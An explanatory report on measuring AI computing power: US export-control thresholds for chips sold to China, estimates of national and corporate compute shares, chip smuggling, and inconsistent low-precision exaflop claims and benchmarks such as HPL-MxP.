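On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The H200 is an H100 with faster and larger memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. A chip still needs a licence, but officials now review each application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

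These limits, like those of 2022, seem to have been set to fit particular products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, which is 1 per cent below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's next generation of chips exceeds both limits; the B200 has a TPP of at least 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second.

BIS defined memory bandwidth broadly to make the limit hard to dodge. The figure includes bandwidth to memory inside and outside the chip's package, as well as to memory the chip reaches over a network, unless the exporter has already counted that traffic as link speed. BIS set no limit on link speed or memory capacity, but exporters must report both.

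The applicant also has to meet conditions on supply and security:

- Sales to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use factory capacity that would have made chips as advanced for American users.
- The total TPP of a product sold to China may not exceed half the total sold for use in the United States since that product came out.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm the specifications.
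- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and military users are barred.

The second condition counts past American sales, and the H200 had been on sale since 2024, so the allowance was already large on the first day. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that exports of this size would still dramatically improve China's capabilities.

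Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the change by saying, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He said the sales would strengthen American technology. In November 2026, three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

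### China's own limits

By July 2026 Washington had licensed more Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chip, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were negligible. The American and Chinese governments were still scrutinising the trade.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese-made chips had taken much of the market. For most of 2026, Beijing's restrictions therefore probably limited H200 sales more than the US formula did.

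### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in another country. A commenter had warned BIS about this after the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance confirming that exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The requirement did not stop a foreign data centre from buying the chips and selling Chinese companies time on them, a gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

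BIS moved to restrict remote access to GPUs with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 758 H100s or 5,070 H20s.

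DeepSeek-V3's cluster had a TPP of about 32 million. A cluster at the new threshold would have needed nearly five months for the pre-training that took DeepSeek 54 days. The rule adds together the TPP of sites that share work as one system, but a company could perhaps stay under the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

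The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. American-owned customers in those countries are largely exempt. Most of the abandoned diffusion rule is now formally repealed. As of early December 2026, the law used TPP to determine which chips need a licence, which applications are considered and how much computing a Chinese company may rent.

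### Is TPP the right measure?

Much of the case for TPP is that it is easy to administer. An exporter has to classify a chip before selling it, and can calculate its TPP from a data sheet in a minute. Speed on a real program would depend on the model, the software and the number of users, which the seller doesn't know. Commerce officials had faced the same problem when they looked at using LINPACK in the export rules in about 2000. In 2023 BIS considered writing a manual for the chip test but decided to simplify the test instead.

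TPP limits are also harder to get around than limits on link speed. Nvidia could slow the H100's links and still sell a chip that trained models nearly as well, but it cannot lower a chip's TPP without slowing its arithmetic. If the aim is to limit how large a model Chinese companies can train, a limit on arithmetic is a reasonable tool. It worked with the H20, since a buyer needed several times as many chips to do the same training.

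Critics reply that arithmetic is only part of what makes an AI chip useful. IAPS points out that faster memory lets developers train larger models, get more out of each chip and use designs such as mixture of experts, which DeepSeek relied on. The critics' best example is the H20, which was well below every arithmetic limit but could beat the H100 at some tasks involved in running models. US auditors had complained in 2000 that the export formula then in use ignored memory speed.

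BIS has partly accepted the criticism, first in the H20 letter and then in the January 2026 rule. But the rule's memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second is more than one and a half times the bandwidth that officials had treated as a risk nine months earlier. The main change was in the policy on how much computing power to sell to China, which a better formula would not have settled.

Separate limits on arithmetic and memory also have a weakness, because a designer can build a chip that reaches both, as the MI325X nearly does. A combined score would avoid this, but regulators would have to decide how much memory bandwidth is worth a trillion operations. The right ratio differs between training and inference, and it changes as developers spend more of their computing on long chains of reasoning.

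The choice of measure also affects how large a sale seems. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post from the debate over the January rule, called the H200 six times as powerful as the H20. That is roughly correct for TPP, where the ratio is 6.7, but the H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. Estimates of a country's total computing power depend on the measure too. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s on TPP and nearly 1.2 million on memory bandwidth.

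## 2019–2026: Chip counts and estimates of national shares

A country's total AI computing power is harder to estimate than the speed of one chip because nobody publishes a full inventory. Chinese companies use a mix of Chinese chips, American chips designed to comply with the export rules, and smuggled American chips. Analysts estimate the total from sales figures, customs records, company announcements and images of data centres. Recent estimates put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at 70 to 80 per cent and China's at 10 to 15 per cent. American officials and politicians have used disputed counts of particular Chinese chips to argue about how strict export controls should be.

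### How analysts count chips

A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, so analysts usually start with those companies' sales. Epoch AI works largely from chip designers' reported revenue. It then assigns the chips to owners using analysts' estimates, company statements and financial filings, according to its *Methodology*.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, the chips Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 rule, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 does 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so those figures imply about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each.

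The method works less well for Huawei, which does not publish its chip sales. Epoch AI's sales estimates also leave out smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon, because they cover only the five largest designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese company among them.

A second method tracks chips across borders. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory, so customs records show where the finished products go next. The analyst then adds the chips China makes for itself. Sales records are better than customs records at showing who paid for a chip.

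Analysts can also estimate the size of a single data centre from satellite images, because its cooling units and substations show roughly how much power it can use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) links power to chips by multiplying each chip's maximum power by 2.03 to cover the network and the rest of the server, and by about 1.1 for cooling and other losses.

- An H100 draws up to 700 watts. 700 × 2.03 × 1.1 is about 1,560 watts.
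- The 200,000 chips of Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, would therefore need about 313 megawatts. Pilz and his co-authors put the figure at about 300.
- Run backwards, the formula turns a 300-megawatt site into about 190,000 H100s.
- If the chips were H20s, which draw 400 watts, the same site could hold about 336,000 of them, with the arithmetic speed of only 50,000 H100s.

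A picture of a data centre is therefore of limited use without some evidence of what is inside. According to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI's separate database of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

### The H100-equivalent

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

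The unit does not account for memory or software, and neither does the US export score. Epoch AI says the conversions are approximate and most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Pilz and his co-authors recommend judging a system's ability to train models by its operations per second, and its ability to run them by its memory bandwidth.

China's 1.5 million imported H20s equal 220,000 H100s in arithmetic performance but about 1.75 million in memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips China had at the end of 2025, which was about two million H100-equivalents measured by arithmetic performance. The bandwidth figure is a best case for running models and a poor measure of how well the chips train them.

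### A dataset of AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim built the first large public dataset of AI supercomputers, because the TOP500 covers few company machines and ranks systems by FP64 speed. They counted any system of AI chips on a single campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at that time.

They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" over every 12-day period from 2019 to early 2025 and found more than 20,000 websites. A language model extracted the names of about 2,500 possible systems, and people checked the entries. The team added TOP500 machines with many accelerators and systems that developers had mentioned when describing their models. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for machines in China and Hong Kong. The paper does not reveal how they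 searched, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had later lost the information or started serving malware.

The team calculated national shares from 470 of the dataset's 825 entries, after removing planned machines, likely duplicates, doubtful reports and systems that were too small. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of these systems' combined FP16 speed and China had about 15 per cent.

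The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It includes about 43 per cent of the H100s that Meta said it had, none of Apple's, and about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for China, such as the H800 and H20. The team argues that the national shares are still sound because the dataset's coverage of China as a whole is similar to its coverage elsewhere. To check this, it used estimates of China's total FP16 speed from IDC, a market research firm, and found that the dataset covered between 10 and 20 per cent of that total in each year from 2020 to 2024.

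The dataset includes so few systems that a single machine can shift the estimated national shares. Colossus alone had slightly more FP16 speed than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. Omitting it would have raised China's share by about three percentage points.

The same problem affects the dataset's most surprising result, that China had about 40 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power at the start of 2022. Pilz and his co-authors say they do not know whether this was real or came from thin data. Here too, the total depended heavily on one machine, OceanLight, an exascale computer that China never submitted to the TOP500. It supplied about a third of the Chinese total at the end of 2021, and without it China's share would have been about 31 per cent. OceanLight was mainly a scientific machine, so counting it does little to show how ready China was to train large AI models.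 The 40 per cent figure is weak support for any claim that export controls, which began in October 2022, caused China's later fall to 15 per cent, and American companies were also buying chips much faster by then.

The paper's conversion into H100-equivalents also widens the gap. The American systems had 4.8 times the 16-bit (FP16) speed of the Chinese ones, but 850,000 H100-equivalents against 110,000, a ratio of 7.7, which the paper's text rounds up to "almost 9 times". The conversion uses the shortest number format known for each system and always divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A system with only a 16-bit figure therefore counts for half as much as it would in a comparison of 16-bit speeds. This probably explains most of the increase in the gap, since Chinese announcements often leave out the type of chip.

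Officials use such data despite these weaknesses. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's figures on AI clusters up to July 2025 and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They left China out of a second chart, of clusters planned up to 2030, for lack of information.

### The newest estimates

In October 2026 Epoch AI published national shares based on customs records and Chinese production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. The American share was still rising and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何's (2026) Taiwanese news report on the release, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

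何 also reports that China had about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. The average chip in China was therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Counting chips without regard to speed would have made China look nearly twice as strong.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | FP16 speed of known AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% |
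| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | The same systems in H100-equivalents | at most 84% | at most 11% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to 2026 | Computing power of chips, by destination | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to 2026 | Number of chips, by destination | not given | about 18% |

The second row gives upper limits because the paper's published total in H100-equivalents covers only the United States, China and the European Union.

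Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or five million H100-equivalents, of which an estimated 3.1 to 4.5 million were in chips of its own design. The five companies' share is close to the share located in the United States, but the two figures measure different things because all five also run data centres abroad.

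Individual sites show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

### Fifty thousand chips at DeepSeek

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but many people doubted that these were all the chips it had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of US export controls. Acquiring that many H100s would have required large-scale smuggling.

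SemiAnalysis also used the number 50,000, but for a mix of chips of the H100's generation. It believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, and that most of the rest were H20s. If all the rest were H20s, the stock would equal about 24,500 H100s in arithmetic performance and 56,000 in memory bandwidth. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s was about double the arithmetic total. DeepSeek could have bought the H800s and H20s legally.

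Pilz and his co-authors recorded 30,000 H20s as probably belonging to DeepSeek but left them out of their analysis because they could not tell whether the chips were in one place. A large stock is plausible because DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had about 1,000 GPUs in 2019 and later spent heavily on two data centres. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had as many chips at the time.

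The two counts supported different policies. If DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, chips were getting past the export rules and Washington needed to enforce them better. If it had matched OpenAI with 2,048 slower chips, perhaps the rules were pointless. A House committee on competition with China took the first view in April 2025, when it cited SemiAnalysis's work and called for tighter controls. Neither argument depended on an exact total. The rumour and DeepSeek's own account could both be roughly right, because a company can train a model on 2,048 chips and use tens of thousands of others to run experiments and serve customers.

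### How many chips Huawei can make

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. He warned Congress not to take much comfort from the estimate, since China was investing heavily and catching up.

The number was low compared with China's imports. Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Low estimates of Huawei's output suggested that the controls were working and that China had little to replace Nvidia with. High estimates supported the opposing argument that, if Huawei could soon supply the whole Chinese market, refusing to sell the H20 would cost Nvidia money and give Huawei customers. Nvidia and some administration officials made similar arguments before Washington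 agreed in July to let H20 sales resume.

Later estimates varied widely, partly because people counted different things. Huawei's 910B has one main piece of silicon, called a die, while the 910C joins two, so 400,000 dies are enough for 400,000 910Bs or 200,000 910Cs. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across its whole range. Huawei had also obtained dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for intermediaries, so it could sell more chips in a year than Chinese factories produced.

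By 2026 the main limit on production was memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. A count of processor dies would not show this limit, because a die without memory cannot become a finished chip.

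Huawei's 910C is close to Nvidia's H100 in arithmetic performance and far ahead of the H20, but behind both in memory bandwidth, according to a February 2026 MUFG America study reported by Tom's Hardware. China's two main sources of legal chips are therefore strong on different measures, so any single metric will overrate one and underrate the other.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in China's total. In a working paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The range in CNAS (2025) is 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS argued that smuggling on this scale seriously undermined the export controls and that stopping it should be a national security priority.

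Epoch AI made a larger estimate in April 2026. It approached the same quantity from two directions:

1. It added up court cases and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains. The alleged total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had found somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent of what happened, with 25 per cent as its middle guess. The result was about 530,000.
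2. It estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and multiplied by how many chips each one sold in a year, then added some for buyers who dealt directly with smugglers. This gave about 700,000.

Blending the two gave an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate for 2024 alone was 169,000 chips, fairly close to the think tank's. Much of the later growth came from faster chips, since Nvidia's B200 had become the most commonly smuggled model.

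Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the first method's alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported tens of thousands more chips than reporters could trace to its data centres. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the untraced chips reached China. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend on the same few newspaper investigations and may count some of the same chips.

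Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap does not show which chips were in the servers.

If the middle estimate is right, smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, but only 3 per cent of the world's. People who want stricter enforcement can cite the first figure, and people who think the American lead is safe can cite the second. Epoch AI began including smuggled Nvidia chips in its ownership figures on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), so older comparisons based on those figures understate China's share.

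Nvidia long denied that its chips were being diverted to China. When the Financial Times found that dealers had sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips there in three months of 2025, the company replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Chief executive Jensen Huang argued that the servers weighed nearly two tons and were easy to track. Quartz reported that Kessler had contradicted him. Quartz also described plans by Chinese firms to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, though the plans do not prove that the firms had obtained the chips.

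On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek. Huang's change of position matters for policy because Nvidia's denials had been an argument against new requirements to track chips after sale, but it does little to settle how many chips have been smuggled.

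### China's official exaflops

Chinese officials publish their own national totals in exaflop/s. A plan that the industry ministry and five other bodies issued in October 2023 set a target of more than 300 exaflop/s by 2025, with 35 per cent of it for "intelligent" computing, meaning AI. The National Data Administration put the total at 280 exaflop/s at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI.

These totals generally assume FP32, which is a poor match for AI chips. An H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, so the same announcement of 100 exaflop/s could mean very different numbers of chips:

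| Format | H100s needed for 100 exaflop/s |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.5 million |
| FP16 | 101,000 |
| FP8 | 51,000 |

In August 2025 China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 788 exaflop/s in mid-2025, almost nine times the 90 exaflop/s reported for the end of 2024. China cannot have installed that many chips in half a year. Officials had apparently switched to FP16, the number format IDC uses. IDC put China's AI computing power at 725 exaflop/s in FP16 at the end of 2024, equal to about 730,000 H100s, so real growth over the six months was probably modest.

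Local announcements are even harder to interpret. Pilz and his co-authors found that Chinese sources often gave a speed without saying which number format it was measured in, combined several sites into one total, or reported server racks instead of chips.

The official totals also count underused machines. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese media, reported that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build data centres, many in remote western regions with cheap electricity, too far from users to answer them quickly. Monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. In July 2025 Reuters reported that some centres ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity and that Beijing planned a national network to sell the surplus.

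Those percentages do not apply to the whole country, because companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba were short of good chips in the same months. But a target in exaflop/s rewards officials for building capacity whether or not anyone uses it, and probably contributed to the surplus.

### What a national share leaves out

Companies may not yet be running all the chips they have bought. Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were operating, assuming installation takes three months. While sales are growing quickly, this delay lowers the operating total most for the country buying fastest, currently the United States.

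A chip can also be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. If a Chinese company trains its models on H100s in Malaysia rented from an American cloud provider, customs records count the chips as Malaysian and an ownership table counts them as American. Ownership and use also differ within the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so Epoch AI's ownership figures credit it to Microsoft, Amazon and others. In September 2026 Epoch AI started separate estimates of chip users, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but they cover only five leading developers.

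The choice of unit can change the trend in estimated national shares as well as their level. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li measured how well the world's chips could run AI agents and found that this capacity grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips explained much of the difference. China gets few of them legally, so on this measure it may be falling behind faster than its share of 8-bit operations suggests, even though the H20 makes its position look stronger when analysts count only memory bandwidth.

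Rented overseas capacity is the hardest part of China's computing power to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity. A colleague separately estimated 2.8 million from the likely demand of Chinese companies, but warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available for rent worldwide at the end of 2025. Renting a tenth of them would have added nearly half to the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies had at home.

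## 2024–2026: Low-precision exaflops as national and corporate claims

Companies and governments also rated single AI machines in exaflop/s, and were no more consistent about number formats than the Chinese ministries had been. Supercomputer centres use the unit for FP64 speed, while American, British and Chinese announcements of "AI exaflops" counted operations on numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. On its product page, Nvidia calls the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips that work as one unit, "an exascale computer in a single rack". Reaching exascale in FP64 would take 347 of these racks, even at their theoretical peak speed.

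### Why AI models can use short numbers

An AI model does most of its arithmetic by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up thousands of the products. Rounding errors in such a sum fall in both directions and largely cancel. Rounding 10,000 numbers that average 0.5 to one decimal place may put each one off by up to 0.05, but their total of about 5,000 will typically be off by only about 3. Chips reduce the error further by keeping the running total in a longer format than the numbers they multiply.

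Training also tolerates noise. Each step adjusts the parameters using a small sample of the data, so the adjustments are already approximate, and later steps correct earlier mistakes. When the model writes text, it only has to rank the likely next words sensibly, and small errors in their scores seldom change the ranking.

Long physical simulations lack this tolerance, so an FP4 operation can't simply replace an FP64 one. Some parts of a simulation can run in shorter formats, but the programmer has to show that the result is still accurate enough.

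### The Nvidia rack at 1.44 exaflop/s

The same rack has very different peak speeds, depending on the format and on what Nvidia assumes about the data:

| Format | Peak with sparsity (petaflop/s) | Peak without sparsity (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1,440 | 720 |
| FP8 | 720 | 360 |
| FP16 | 360 | 180 |
| FP32 | – | 5.76 |
| FP64 | – | 2.88 |

Sparsity means that many of the numbers are zero. A developer can set the least important half of a model's parameters to zero, two in every group of four, and Nvidia's circuits then skip the multiplications by zero. The chip finishes the same matrix in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations toward the chip's speed. US export officials leave them out when they score a chip. Developers of large language models rarely use this method, since it takes extra training and usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

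According to a footnote on Nvidia's page for the newer GB300 rack, the listed speeds of its matrix circuits assume sparsity unless marked otherwise. SemiAnalysis lists the GB200's speeds without sparsity as 10 petaflop/s per chip in FP4 and 2.5 in a 16-bit format. Multiplying these by 72 chips gives the 720 and 180 petaflop/s in the table.

The rack's headline speed of 1.44 exaflop/s is therefore eight times its FP16 speed without sparsity. The shorter format accounts for a factor of four and skipping zeros for a factor of two. The headline speed is also 500 times the rack's FP64 speed. In FP64, the Nvidia rack has about a thousandth of El Capitan's peak, but comparing 1.44 exaflop/s with El Capitan's LINPACK result of 1.809 exaflop/s would suggest that one cabinet nearly matched the fastest American supercomputer, which fills 87 racks.

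### National announcements

Britain opened Isambard-AI, a national AI machine in Bristol, in July 2025 and advertised 21 exaflop/s of "AI performance". Its 5,448 Nvidia chips each have an FP8 peak of 3.96 petaflop/s with sparsity, or 21.6 exaflop/s in total. On LINPACK the machine reached 0.217 exaflop/s, about a hundredth of the advertised speed.

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that two machines for Argonne National Laboratory would together have 110,000 chips and 2,200 exaflop/s of AI performance. That is 20 petaflop/s per chip, the GB200's FP4 rate with sparsity. The total is about 100 times the figure quoted for Britain's Isambard-AI, but a factor of two comes from quoting FP4 instead of FP8. In FP16 without sparsity, the Argonne machines have a peak of about 275 exaflop/s and Isambard-AI about 5.4, a ratio of roughly 50.

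The choice of number format can reverse a comparison between countries. In FP16, the two Argonne machines would have about a third of the 788 exaflop/s that China reported as its total for mid-2025, apparently in the same format. Their lower-precision figure, however, is nearly three times China's total.

### HPL-MxP

A supercomputer centre that wants credit for low-precision hardware can run HPL-MxP, the companion test that lets a machine do most of its work in short formats but still requires an FP64-quality answer. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the procedure:

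1. The program generates a dense system of equations, as in LINPACK, but enlarges the coefficients on the diagonal so that it can eliminate unknowns without swapping rows. It may rescale the numbers to fit the narrow range of a short format.
2. It factors the matrix in low precision. Factoring turns the matrix into two triangular ones, and it is the same elimination that takes nearly all of LINPACK's time. An implementation might process the panels in FP32 and do the large matrix multiplications in FP16.
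3. It uses the two factors to work out a rough solution.
4. It puts that solution back into the original equations in FP64, measures how far each is from balancing, and uses the low-precision factors to estimate a correction. It repeats this until the answer is accurate enough. A run that needs more than 50 rounds is invalid.
5. It applies the same error check as LINPACK.
6. It divides LINPACK's operation count, about (2/3)n³, by the total time, including any rescaling and the correction rounds.

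A rough factor can give an accurate answer, as the equation 3x = 1 shows. Suppose the low-precision step stores the reciprocal of 3 as 0.33. The first solution is x = 0.33, which leaves an error of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Multiplying that error by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, so x becomes 0.3333. The error is now 0.0001, and the next correction gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, although the stored reciprocal stays at 0.33. The full test uses GMRES, a more robust relative of this method.

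The corrections take very little arithmetic. For a system of ten million equations, factoring needs about 6.7 × 10^20 operations and each correction round about 4 × 10^14, so 50 rounds add 0.003 per cent to the operation count. The corrections take a larger share of the time because all the nodes have to wait for one another.

El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, 9.2 times its LINPACK speed. This means that a machine working only in FP64 would have needed 16.7 exaflop/s to solve the same problem in the same time. Japan's Fugaku passed one exaflop/s on HPL-MxP in 2020, before the United States or China did on LINPACK, though Fugaku's own LINPACK speed was only a little over 0.4 exaflop/s.

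*HPL MxP*, a page of technical notes on the test, describes it as heavily lopsided towards low-precision speed. Halving the numerical precision roughly doubles the score, although the machine solves the same problem to the same accuracy. Operators began submitting FP8 runs around November 2025, according to the notes, and the rules now require at least FP16. The test also leaves out row swaps, which reduces the messages between nodes and makes the problem easier than many real ones. When Dongarra and Luszczek factored ordinary random matrices without swapping rows, the errors grew by a factor of 100 to 100,000, so the test has to use specially prepared matrices.

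A machine's gain on HPL-MxP over LINPACK therefore mostly shows what kind of chips it has. The Japanese company SoftBank's AI machine, CHIE-4, had the largest gain on the June 2026 list, at 24.4 times, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). insideHPC reported its HPL-MxP score in the previous edition as 3.3 exaflop/s, which implies a LINPACK speed of only about 0.135 exaflop/s. LineShine, the Chinese machine that beat El Capitan on LINPACK, gained 3.6 times because it has no low-precision accelerators. American machines held the top three places on HPL-MxP.

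### Colossus and El Capitan

xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 chips of the H100's generation in early 2025. El Capitan had 43,808 AMD accelerators when it first led the list, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*. AMD rates each at about 0.98 petaflop/s in FP16. The table compares peak speeds without sparsity and adds an imaginary cluster of 200,000 chips from Nvidia's newer GB300 rack:

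| System | Chips | FP64 peak (exaflop/s) | FP16 peak (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 43,808 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Colossus, early 2025 | 200,000 | 6.8 | 198 |
| Imaginary GB300 cluster | 200,000 | 0.28 | 500 |

Colossus had 4.6 times El Capitan's peak FP16 performance. More surprisingly, it also had 2.4 times El Capitan's peak FP64 performance, because the H100 is still quite good at FP64 and xAI had so many H100s.

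Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system that did enter the TOP500, gives a rough idea of what Colossus could have scored. Eagle reached 561 petaflop/s on LINPACK with 14,400 H100s, or 39 teraflop/s per chip. That is above the H100's ordinary FP64 rate of 34 teraflop/s because LINPACK can use the chip's faster matrix circuits. At Eagle's rate per chip, Colossus would have reached 7.8 exaflop/s. Colossus was 14 times as large and would have lost some efficiency, but even half that score would have put it well ahead of every machine on the 2026 lists.

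Companies have little reason to run the test. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, five hours on 200,000 chips would cost $2 million, not counting the days engineers need to tune a machine of that size. An AI company sells the output of its models, which doesn't depend on FP64 speed. Competitors could also learn about the company's hardware from a published result.

The next generation of AI clusters will have even less reason to submit LINPACK results. The GB300 rack runs at only 0.1 petaflop/s in FP64, 1/29 of the GB200 rack's speed, so the hypothetical cluster in the table could not reach exascale on LINPACK despite having by far the highest FP16 speed. The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), in a year of record spending on AI data centres.

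James, in *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign*, argues that Western labs no longer chase LINPACK with their fastest machines. That is true of the AI companies, but the US nuclear weapons laboratories still buy machines for FP64 simulation, and one of these, El Capitan, held first place until June 2026. Sellers still use the ranking when it helps them. HPE (2025), which built El Capitan, advertised two "sovereign AI factories" as the most powerful systems on the TOP500 in Canada and Central Asia.

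### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

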